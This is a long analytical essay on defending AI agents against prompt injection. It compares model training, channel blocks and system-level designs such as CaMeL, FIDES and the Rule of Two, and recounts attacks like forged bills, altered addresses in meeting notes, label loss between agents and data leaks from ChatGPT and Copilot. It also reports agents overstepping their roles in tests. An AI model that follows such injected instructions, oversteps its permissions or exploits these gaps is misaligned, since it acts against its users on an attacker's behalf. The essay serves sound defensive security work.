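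But these trained models resist some attacks that their training left out, which a true blocklist could not do. Instruction hierarchy training made GPT-3.5 Turbo better at resisting jailbreaks, although the data contained none. SecAlign's training examples were simple pasted instructions, yet the trained models also withstood optimised attacks. GPT-Red's success rates fell in scenarios that OpenAI had kept out of training, although the attacker was the same. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attack success after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, but Anthropic helped with Gray Swan's competition, so its developers may know that style of attack well.

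Training a model to ignore injected instructions is more like training Graham's spam filter, which recognised many messages it had never seen but still needed retraining as spammers changed their words. The defeat of StruQ and Meta SecAlign shows how far outside the training data a determined attacker can get. It is harder to tell how far today's models generalise, because their developers mostly test them with attackers they already have. A more informative experiment would leave a whole family of attacks out of training, then let a new attacker search for attacks in that family.

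The case for training looks weaker when results are compared across channels. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding, but when it operated a screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is better than before at resisting injections in web pages and tool results, but worse at resisting them in text that users paste into the chat. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text among the topics on which the model differs from Opus 5.

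Training a model to give the user's message more authority than a web page may explain the trouble with pasted text. When an employee pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the email becomes part of the user's message, so its instructions get the same authority as the employee's own. StruQ has the same weakness, because it can protect the model only if the application puts outside text into the data section.

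The defence still depends on the channel, because the application must label each piece of text correctly and the training must cover each kind of label. This still seems easier than listing every server that might pass data on, since an application can usually distinguish text from the user's keyboard from text returned by a tool. It could also mark pasted passages, though it can't always tell whether the user wrote them.

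Some attacks also involve no instruction for the model to ignore. In August 2026, Willison discussed one that Rehberger had demonstrated on a coding agent. A reader pointed out that the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website, and Willison agreed, calling the attack a "confused environment attack". The harm came from the environment in which the agent worked, so training the model to ignore injected instructions would not have helped.

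### Instructions the model should follow

A model that ignored everything in its reading that looks like an instruction could be very safe, but it would be much less useful. A programming agent has to follow the setup steps in a project's documentation, and an assistant that handles forms has to follow the directions on them. The instruction hierarchy simplifies by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned, which would rule out both.

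*ReasAlign* (2026) trains a model to work out what the user wants, look for embedded instructions that conflict with it, and then continue with the original task. A second model scores several of the model's lines of reasoning and picks the best. On one benchmark, ReasAlign completed 94.6% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded in 3.6% of cases. Meta SecAlign completed 56.4%, and attacks on it succeeded in 74.4%. The benchmark uses fixed attacks, so the result doesn't show how ReasAlign would fare against an attacker like GPT-Red.

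*AlignSentinel* (2026) uses the same idea in a classifier. It sorts outside text into text with no instructions, text with instructions that fit the user's task, and text with instructions that conflict with it. This is better than only checking whether text contains instructions, because it lets the agent read an ordinary manual.

Developers can test a trained model on harmless requests to see whether the training has made it less useful. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6, using tasks designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and found the model's normal abilities unaffected. That is encouraging, although OpenAI designed the tasks itself.

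The way a model refuses matters too. The security company Reco compared Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and found nearly identical safety scores. Opus usually explained that it had found a suspicious instruction and declined to follow it. Fable returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus. An empty response to an attack is safe, but if a harmless document triggered one, the user could not find out which sentence had caused it.

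Checking instructions against the user's task doesn't help with the fraudulent bill in *AutoDojo*, because an instruction about where to send the money fits the task. Payment software that held back any transfer to a new account would stop the theft even if the model followed the instruction.

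## Limiting what an agent can do after reading untrusted text

A hold on payments to new accounts is a system-level defence, and an attacker cannot disable it by writing instructions in a bill. People who favour such defences assume that some injection will eventually mislead the model. Channel controls cover only the channels that developers anticipated, and training lowers the success rate of attacks but not to zero, so developers should design the system to limit the harm a misled model can do. Microsoft compares this with memory protections, which keep a programming flaw from leading to a break-in.

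OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise advises that outside text should never by itself authorise a consequential action. In one of its examples, text in a code project tells a programming agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The agent may obey and propose the change, but the project's rules block unsafe changes, and the agent has no permission to merge its work.

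### A planner that never reads the mail

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. A request to summarise the latest email would run like this:

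1. The privileged model calls the tool that fetches the email.
2. The controller stores the email under the name $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer back to the privileged model if the answer comes from a fixed list, such as a set of categories, because software can check that it is on the list.

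Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

The design also leaves a gap that Willison had not noticed. An attacker can't add a step to the plan but can change the values the plan uses, such as the address an email goes to. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed this out in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to deal with it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

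1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter built for CaMeL runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from outside text, a quarantined model extracts it. This model has no tools and must return the expected type of value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value derived from other values inherits their labels.
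5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It can then make the call, refuse it or ask the user.

### Sending Bob a document

The CaMeL paper uses the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The plan is to find the notes, extract both, fetch the document and send it.

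The table shows what would happen under each design if an attacker could edit the notes, assuming CaMeL's policy checks both the recipient and who may read the file.

| What the attacker puts in the notes | Two-model design | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to send every file to an outsider | Fails, because the plan has no such step | Fails for the same reason |
| The attacker's address instead of Bob's | The attacker gets the document | The software stops and asks the user, because the address is unknown and came from the notes |
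| The name of a file that Bob may not read | Bob gets the file | The software blocks the email |
| The name of a different file that Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong file | Bob gets the wrong file |

CaMeL lets the last attack through because the email sends a permitted file to a permitted person, and the policy doesn't include which document Bob wanted. CaMeL would also deliver the right document with a price that someone had changed, because the labels record where the document came from, not whether it is correct.

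### Labels in Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, an older field of computer security that tracks where data comes from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea in FIDES, a system from Microsoft.

Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, the readers of a summary of both are

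{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

FIDES applies two main rules before a tool call:

- The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to it.
- The agent may send data only to people who are all in the data's set of readers.

Developers can adjust the first rule for each tool. For example, they could require a message's recipient to come from trusted data but allow its text to come from a web search.

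CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, whereas the planner in FIDES chooses one step at a time. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables whose contents the planner can't read. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in their email, the planner's next step depends on whether there is one. A quarantined model reads the emails and answers yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. An attacker can still cause a false "yes" that leads to an unwanted calendar entry, but can't send the planner a new instruction through a yes-or-no answer.

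Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. With FIDES but without its rules, 21 succeeded, and with the rules none did. The researchers had labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to label more of its data as untrusted or accept some risk.

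The guarantee covers only the data that the agent puts into a tool call, so an outsider can still learn things from which calls the agent makes and in what order. ZombieAgent used this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it as too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid an agent that had read something secret from using any tool whose effects an outsider can see.

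### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can also limit an agent without tracking every value. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more than data theft, because C includes actions such as deleting a file.

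Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The developer can keep out untrusted text by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, or keep it away from private data by running it in a test environment without real data. To limit what it can send, the developer can restrict it to trusted recipients or have the user check each draft. An agent's capabilities may also change during a session. For instance, it can browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

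The rule works only if the control meant to remove a property does remove it. Meta suggests that a travel assistant with private data could browse the web safely if it asked for confirmation before bookings and opened only addresses from trusted sources, never ones it had built itself. But if some of those addresses belong to an attacker, the assistant's choice among them can still leak data, as with ZombieAgent. The assistant would then have all three properties, even though its developer had counted only two.

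### Judging the origin instead of the wording

The rules in CaMeL and FIDES depend on where the data came from and what the action would do, so unlike a blocklist, they don't have to recognise attacks. A label would have marked the EchoLeak email as outside mail however the attacker phrased it.

Limiting the agent's actions also helps with the fraudulent bill that no filter could tell from an honest one. A rule can hold any payment for approval if the payee came from an unverified document. The rule doesn't distinguish between the two bills, so the honest supplier has to wait too. Making the bill more convincing doesn't help the attacker, who would need a source to be mislabelled or the policy to allow a harmful action.

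Labels on an agent's data can get lost, however, much as downloaded Office documents lost theirs inside container files.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found this when one agent calls another. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without extra policies, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the instruction as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its written request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and its planner added a step to email the outsider.

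The fix is to send instructions and data between agents separately, so that the third agent's planner never reads the summary. In a benchmark of such systems, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the fix. The loss of labels therefore did let attacks succeed in those tests, but rarely.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a subtler leak inside CaMeL. Suppose a program starts with the public value "rich = true" and changes it to false only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the value as secret when it changes. If the balance is high, the value stays public, so CaMeL allows an email that depends on it, and the email reveals that the balance is high. An attacker can't write the program directly, so the planner would have to produce such code from the user's request.

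Garby and colleagues built a programming language for agents in which every value keeps its label, and used a computer to check their proofs that the labels work. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack failed in all but two of 1,296 runs. A general fix like this is possible because the gap is in the software rather than in a model's judgement.

### How much work the agent can still do

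*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) relaxes CaMeL's design to keep the agent more flexible. Its starting point is that an ordinary agent keeps everything it has read and rereads it at every step. In tasks with four tool calls and no defense, an injection in the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for one in the third.

In AgentSys, the main agent never receives the raw result of a tool call:

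1. Before calling a tool, the main agent lists the fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address.
2. A temporary worker agent reads the result and fills in the fields. It does not see the user's request or the main agent's memory.
3. If the worker tries to take an action with outside effects, another model checks the action against the user's request and the list of earlier calls. This checker sees none of the raw text.
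4. If the checker refuses, the software removes instructions from the text and tries again a limited number of times.
5. The main agent receives only the completed fields.

Wen and colleagues compared AgentSys with other defences on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini. Progent, also in the table, checks each tool call against a policy on what the agent may do. Tokens are a rough measure of running cost.

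| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 48.3% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 33.4% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| Progent | 63.4% | 47.0% | 7.2% | 2.60 million |
| AgentSys | 64.4% | 52.9% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another rival system, reports nearly the same result from its own run of CaMeL, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of 97 tasks.

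Both results come from people promoting a competing system. CaMeL's creators, by contrast, wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, and Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of those creators, describe its loss of completed tasks as comparatively modest. The choice of model probably explains some of the disagreement. CaMeL's planner has to write a working program without seeing any of the data, which is hard for a small model like GPT-4o-mini. The policy also matters. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

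AgentSys gives up the guarantee to complete more tasks. The main agent still reads the text in the filled-in fields, and an attacker can put an instruction in a field meant for a name. When another model repeatedly revised the injections, the attack success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking. Both rates are still low for adaptive attacks on a small model.

FIDES's completion rate fell most where tasks depended on outside text. With its rules on, GPT-4o completed 59% of office tasks, down from 75% for an ordinary agent without rules. In banking, the rate fell from 98.8% to 52.5%. The agent had to choose its next step from what it read in 44% of banking tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks. Some banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. A better model can't complete those tasks under the rules, though it can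 help with others. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%, because o1 was better at using the variables.

The problem is worse for agents that operate a screen, because they normally look at it before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner wrote the whole plan in advance, with branches for every pop-up or error it could foresee. The average plan had 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for plans in AgentDojo. These agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that worked without this restriction.

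An attacker can also steer such an agent into the wrong branch of its plan. If the plan says to close any cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a system that checks the requests an agent sends, but leaves open how to catch a request that looks valid but has a harmful effect.

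Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time. Those that controlled the agent's actions either made the agent up to three times as expensive to run or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

### Policies and approval prompts

Somebody has to decide which sources a company trusts, which actions are consequential and who may read each file. A policy that is too loose lets data leak, and one that is too strict keeps stopping the agent. Willison is "deeply nervous" about leaving such decisions to users, and says that after two decades in the field he still doesn't fully understand the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

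Limits are easier to set for an agent with one narrow job. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies a set of restrictive designs to ten kinds of application, from simple operating system assistants to software engineering agents, so that each has limits suited to its work.

When a policy can't settle whether to allow an action, the user usually has to approve or reject it. In 2023 Willison predicted that people would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, so approval would likely "catastrophically fail" as a security measure. He also pointed out that approving every step is the kind of tedious work an assistant is supposed to remove.

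The 93% approval rate among Claude Code's users fits this prediction but doesn't prove it. Most requests were probably harmless, so a careful user would have approved most of them too. A better test would insert harmful requests and count how many users approve.

Still, frequent approval prompts could make users careless. Someone who answers 20 a day sees about 5,000 in a working year. If only one is an attack, the user can get used to clicking "OK" because it is safe the other 4,999 times. Expertise may not help much either. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email in 2025 while tired from jet lag.

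Designers can make approval prompts rarer and more informative. OpenAI's guide recommends reserving approval for unusual or consequential actions and showing the proposed effect, the affected data and the destination. In the case of Bob's document, the user would have a chance to notice the theft if the prompt showed the file's name and the unfamiliar address, but not if it showed only a request to use email.

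Some agents work in the background, where no user is available to approve their actions. Meta is researching the use of other models to supervise these agents. Users would no longer tire of approving actions, but approval would again depend on a model's judgement, which an attacker may be able to influence.

### False answers

An injection can do harm without making the agent act. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could contain an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. FIDES would deliver that summary because it treats replies to the user as inconsequential and checks only tool calls. Meta's rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers either.

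An employee who acts on a false summary can do what the agent could not, as in Barracuda's invoice example. A check in the payment software would still catch a payment to the wrong account, because it applies to people as well as agents. No such check exists to stop someone from missing a meeting or turning down a job applicant because of a false summary.

Software that tracks where data comes from could label summaries that draw on mail from outside the company. The label could make a false summary less convincing, but the reader would still have to decide whether to believe it.

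### What products had adopted by late 2026

The system-level defences that vendors have described for the main commercial assistants are mostly simpler than CaMeL or FIDES. Examples are ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, the checkpoint in Claude Cowork's sealed environment, and Outlook's rule that only the user can send emails that Copilot drafts.

These measures remove a tool, restrict a destination or hold an action for approval. They don't require software to track each piece of data through a task, so they are easier to add to an existing product. But they are less precise. Lockdown Mode, for example, blocks harmless live web pages along with dangerous ones.

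In July 2025 Microsoft listed FIDES under research, separately from the defences it was already using, and said such work would be the basis for its next generation. Microsoft has also published a tutorial on FIDES for developers who want to try it. OpenAI's August 2026 guide recommends limiting each agent's permissions to its current task, but leaves companies to set many of those limits.

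## Where a defence has to sit: what the cases share and where they differ

A developer can limit an agent's actions and also block its channels, so they have to decide how much to rely on each. The table compares ten blocks from the earlier cases and lists what defenders did after each one failed.

| Block | Assumption that failed | Next fix | What the block still achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's url_safe check | Stolen data must appear inside an address | OpenAI tightened the check | Slowed theft to a letter per request |
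| ChatGPT's ban on altered addresses | An address copied unchanged reveals nothing | An undisclosed repair, then the public-index rule | Stopped theft in a single request |
| ChatGPT's offline code container | Code without connections can't send data | OpenAI closed the DNS route | Stopped direct connections |
| Claude's page-fetching rule | Links on fetched pages are safe to follow | Anthropic removed that exception | Stopped addresses that the model had built |
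| Copilot's list of image servers | Microsoft's servers won't pass data on | Microsoft patched each attack | Stopped direct requests to the attacker |
| Claude Cowork's list of domains | Anthropic's own domain is a safe destination | A checkpoint that accepts only the session's key | Stopped uploads to unlisted sites |
| Text filters such as PIGuard | New attacks resemble old ones | Retraining, or limits on actions | Halved adapted attacks on a small model |
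| Keyword rules for spam | Spammers keep their vocabulary | Filters that learn from new mail | Caught most spam with a few words |
| Virus signatures | Copies of a virus share some bytes | Watching behaviour, limiting privileges | Caught known malware cheaply |
| Office's macro block | Files from the internet carry a label | Microsoft repaired part of the labelling | Drove most criminals off macros |

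In the first six cases, the check examined an address, a server's name or a network connection, not the attacker's wording. Its developers had overlooked something that the address or server could do. The text filters, keyword rules and virus signatures failed because attackers changed the form of an attack and kept its effect.

### The argument against blocking channels

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

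1. Agents keep gaining channels, so a list of blocked routes is never complete.
2. The harm a text can do depends on what it means for the user's task, whatever route it took.
3. A checker can judge that meaning only if it interprets the text as the model will.
4. A defence therefore belongs in the model that reads the text, or on the consequences of its reading.

### Do agents keep gaining channels?

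Some new channels don't involve documents, and one of them is a faked click. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the company Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. The extension starts any of nine built-in tasks when it detects a click, but it never checked that a person had clicked. Any other extension in the browser could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had let Claude act without asking, this happened silently.

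Teams of agents add more attack channels. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) lists 14 ways to attack such a team. Four use messages between agents, which bypass a filter at the edge of the system, and three work through the agent that coordinates the others. In a test system of six agents, 67% of the agents overstepped their role in at least one way, despite standing instructions meant to prevent this.

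This is an old difficulty in computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) call security a "negative kind of requirement" because designers have to anticipate every possible threat to show that nobody can misuse a system. OpenAI's engineers, for example, cut their container off from the internet but missed the DNS lookups.

But the premise is only partly right. Agents gain channels because vendors add features, and vendors can also remove features, as OpenAI does in Lockdown Mode. Many of the leaks also used channels that already existed when the vendor wrote its rule but that the rule didn't cover.

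Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They also say designers should be wary of relying on the result of an earlier check, because permissions change. Copilot Personal broke this principle when its safeguard covered only the first of two identical requests, and so did ChatGPT's iPhone app when it loaded images without the url_safe check. Salesforce relied on an outdated permission when its policy still allowed a domain that the company no longer owned.

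These are ordinary programming faults, and a team can repair them without solving prompt injection. The best repair is usually a single checkpoint that every request has to pass, like the one in Claude Cowork, but this is difficult in practice. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs, had become a staple of security work, while complete mediation, the rule that every request must be checked, had "failed to thrive".

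### Does harm depend on the task?

The premise about meaning holds up well for incoming text. An honest bill and a forged one, for instance, can arrive by the same email route. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the way con artists manipulate people, more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. A rule that looks for suspicious formatting would not catch such text.

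A model that obeys injected instructions uses the user's permissions on a stranger's behalf. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write usage statistics into its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

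Hardy considers the obvious repairs, and all of them are checks on the file's name:

- The compiler could refuse files outside the user's directory, but users often have good reason to send output elsewhere.
- It could refuse its own directory, but some users might have legitimate access to files there.
- It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

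Lists of trusted domains have the same weakness, because a domain name doesn't show who is asking to use the domain or on whose authority.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and no way to keep them apart. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing records could not hand over a capability for them, so the compiler wouldn't need to check any names.

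Agents have a worse form of the compiler's problem. Microsoft points out that if a misled agent sends phishing links to the user's colleagues, the messages pass the standard checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, proposes capabilities as the answer for agents too. Cowork's session key is close to a capability, since it permits uploads only to the user's account.

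Capabilities would help an agent less than they helped the compiler. The compiler's programmers knew which output was statistics and which was debugging, so they could write down which permission went with each. A model has to work out from text which permissions a request needs, and an attacker can influence that judgement. If an agent holds one capability for reading the mailbox and another for sending mail, injected instructions can still make it use both. So the agent has to start each task with few capabilities.

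The premise about meaning is much weaker for outgoing text. A thief gains nothing from a password until it reaches a place where the thief can read it, so a rule that keeps data from leaving can prevent the theft without anyone judging what the injected text meant. This is the best reason to keep blocking outgoing channels.

### Does a checker have to interpret text as the model does?

The classic evidence comes from network security. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied monitors that watch a network for signs of a break-in. A monitor receives a copy of every packet, a small unit of data sent between computers, and searches the contents for known attack patterns. The monitor and the receiving computer each reassemble the packets, and they can end up with different text.

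Suppose a monitor searches for the word ATTACK. The attacker sends the word one letter per packet and adds a packet, containing X, that the receiving computer will discard as damaged. The computer therefore reads ATTACK, but a monitor that doesn't check for damage reads ATTXACK and raises no alarm.

A stricter monitor may instead discard a packet that the computer accepts, and so miss part of the attack. Which packets the monitor should accept depends on the receiving computer's operating system, and can even depend on whether that computer has run out of memory. Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products and found ways past all of them. None recognised their test attack when it arrived in fragmented packets. They thought many of the flaws were easy to fix, but some had no obvious solution unless the receiving computer could report to the monitor which packets it had accepted.

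Several defences for assistants failed because they did not match how another part of the system handled the same text. xAI's filters apparently checked Grok's input without decoding it, and Grok then decoded it. Microsoft's software removed links written in one notation from Copilot's answers, but the display software recognised two. In SearchLeak the problem was timing, because the browser requested an image before the cleaning step had finished. The proof that some models defeat every fast filter covers an extreme case, in which the filter lacks the computing power to interpret what the model can.

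Microsoft is studying a detector called TaskTracker that addresses this mismatch directly by examining the model's internal activity while it processes the text, rather than the text alone (Microsoft). This resembles the information from the receiving end that Ptacek and Newsham wanted. TaskTracker would probably not help with the forged bill, since the model can interpret the bill correctly and still have no reason to doubt it.

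A check on an exit also has to interpret what it checks, but this is easier because web addresses follow a published format, while an instruction can be worded in any way. The check can still be wrong, as when url_safe approved Bing's redirect links.

### Checking where the action takes effect

A check that depends on what the user wanted should be made where that information is available. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) reached this conclusion about reliability in computer networks. Its main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. With a perfect network, the file could still be damaged on A's disk, in the copying software, in either computer's memory, or when one of the computers crashes.

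The program therefore needs a check of its own:

1. It stores a checksum, a short number calculated from the file's contents, with the original on A.
2. After the transfer, it reads the finished copy back from B's disk and calculates the checksum again.
3. If the two numbers match, the transfer is complete. If they differ, it starts again.

Once this check exists, a better network means fewer repeats, but the final copy is no more correct than before.

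A network at MIT checked data on each hop between gateway computers, but not while the data sat inside a gateway. Programmers assumed that the network was reliable. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand. Copilot's defences had a similar gap. Microsoft checked the email, the answer and the browser's request, but EchoLeak sent the data out through the Teams server, which came after all three checks.

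For an agent, the end is wherever an action takes effect. Payment software can look up the account a supplier used last time, which a mail filter normally can't. Saltzer and colleagues warn that finding the right end takes care, because it depends on the application. When an agent only writes a summary, the end is the person who reads it, and that person may have no record to compare it with.

The argument for reliability doesn't fully carry over to security. An attacker can study a defence and adapt to it, unlike a faulty gateway. Retrying can fix a failed transfer but can't undo a leak. A checksum also works because the correct result is already known, while an agent often has to find out what the correct result is.

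Saltzer and colleagues also see a use for checks along the way. They describe a network that loses one message in a hundred. A file of 100 messages would arrive complete about 37% of the time, and a file of 500 less than 1% of the time, so the copying program would spend most of its time repeating transfers. Simple measures to make the network more reliable solve this, even if they are imperfect. A text filter can help approval prompts in a similar way. If it removes most crude injections, fewer suspicious actions reach the user, who is then more likely to read each prompt.

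They even recommend something close to an exit control. An application has to encrypt its own messages, because only it can manage the keys properly and confirm who sent what. But they would also consider having the network encrypt everything, as another barrier against a misbehaving program that tries to send out information. The two kinds of encryption serve different purposes, so neither can replace the other. Rickard writes in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark returned to the subject in 2000 because the internet by then had many users, such as spammers, who didn't care about other people's interests.

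Research on agent security has mostly studied attacks on what the model takes in, such as prompt injection. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with such attacks, and four papers (4.7%) dealt with flaws in how agents act, such as misuse of tools. The split exaggerates the neglect of how agents act, since a paper on prompt injection may also propose limits on actions. But papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences of any kind by 3.9 to 1.

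### The fix for SQL injection

Programmers have solved SQL injection almost completely. A defence that filters out characters with a special meaning in database commands, such as quotation marks, damages names like O'Brien. It also fails whenever the programmer overlooks a dangerous character or another way to encode one.

Parameterised queries, whose separate slots StruQ imitates, made such filtering unnecessary. The programmer writes a fixed template, such as "find the customer whose name is ___". The database interprets the command before it handles the visitor's text, so that text can only fill the blank.

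In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. Language models have no such distinction, and training, marking and detection are all attempts to add it.

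He prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair the compiler, but on this view nobody can fully repair the model, so developers have to reduce the chance of an attack and the harm it can do. David C gives this advice:

- Constrain the system's actions with safeguards that don't depend on a language model.
- Be wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.
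- Log failed tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so early failures may give them away.
- If the remaining risk is unacceptable, consider not using a language model for the job.

He also likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. This simple rule would have stopped most of the thefts from ChatGPT and Copilot, but it is very strict. If a stranger proposes a meeting, the agent can't check the user's calendar because the stranger has no access to it.

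David C is right about the model, but a whole system can come closer to a parameterised query than his title suggests. CaMeL fixes the steps of a task before any outside text arrives, much as a parameterised query fixes the command before any values are filled in. Neither design guarantees that the values are correct. An attacker could still make CaMeL send Bob the wrong document, just as a visitor can type a false name into a form. The resemblance ends when a user asks an agent to do whatever a document says, because no one can plan those steps in advance. David C also points developers to the CaMeL paper, so this is a difference of emphasis.

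According to David C, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins. He fears that companies are now repeating this pattern by building language models into most of their software.

### What a block can do without understanding the text

The argument against channel blocks is strongest against blocklists. It is weaker against allowlists and isolation, which fail in other ways.

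| Control | What happens when its author overlooks something | Case | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The overlooked item gets through, often unnoticed | Reworded injections | Constant updates |
| Allowlist | An item left off can't get through, but an entry may permit more than its author knew | Bing in Copilot's policy | Interrupted work |
| Isolation | Data leaves by a connection nobody thought of | DNS lookups from ChatGPT's container | Lost features |

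Saltzer and Schroeder recommend basing access decisions on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a system of permissions tends to refuse a legitimate request, and the user complains, whereas a mistake in a system of exclusions tends to allow an improper request, which may go unnoticed. Security teachers now call the first failing closed and the second failing open, as in Portland State University's course notes, *Access Control and Authorization*.

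Copilot's list shows the limit of this advice. An entry that permits too much can go unnoticed as easily as a gap in a blocklist.

Developers also have to decide what happens when the check breaks down. Ptacek and Newsham note that a monitor that only watches a network fails open, meaning that traffic continues without protection if an attacker overloads the monitor, whereas a good firewall cuts the connection when it crashes. Likewise, if a text filter runs out of time on a very long email, the assistant can either read the email unscreened or refuse to read it.

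Isolation is meant to provide a stronger property. Saltzer and Schroeder define confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it can't release the data. A company that gives an agent its files wants this. OpenAI's container came close, and the DNS leak was a fault in the boundary that OpenAI could fix permanently, because an injected instruction can't reopen a closed connection, however it is worded. But confinement only protects against data theft, so an injected instruction can still make the agent give false answers.

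A complete block on a file type or feature has a similar advantage over a list of bad examples. Microsoft's macro block, for example, did not require examining any macros.

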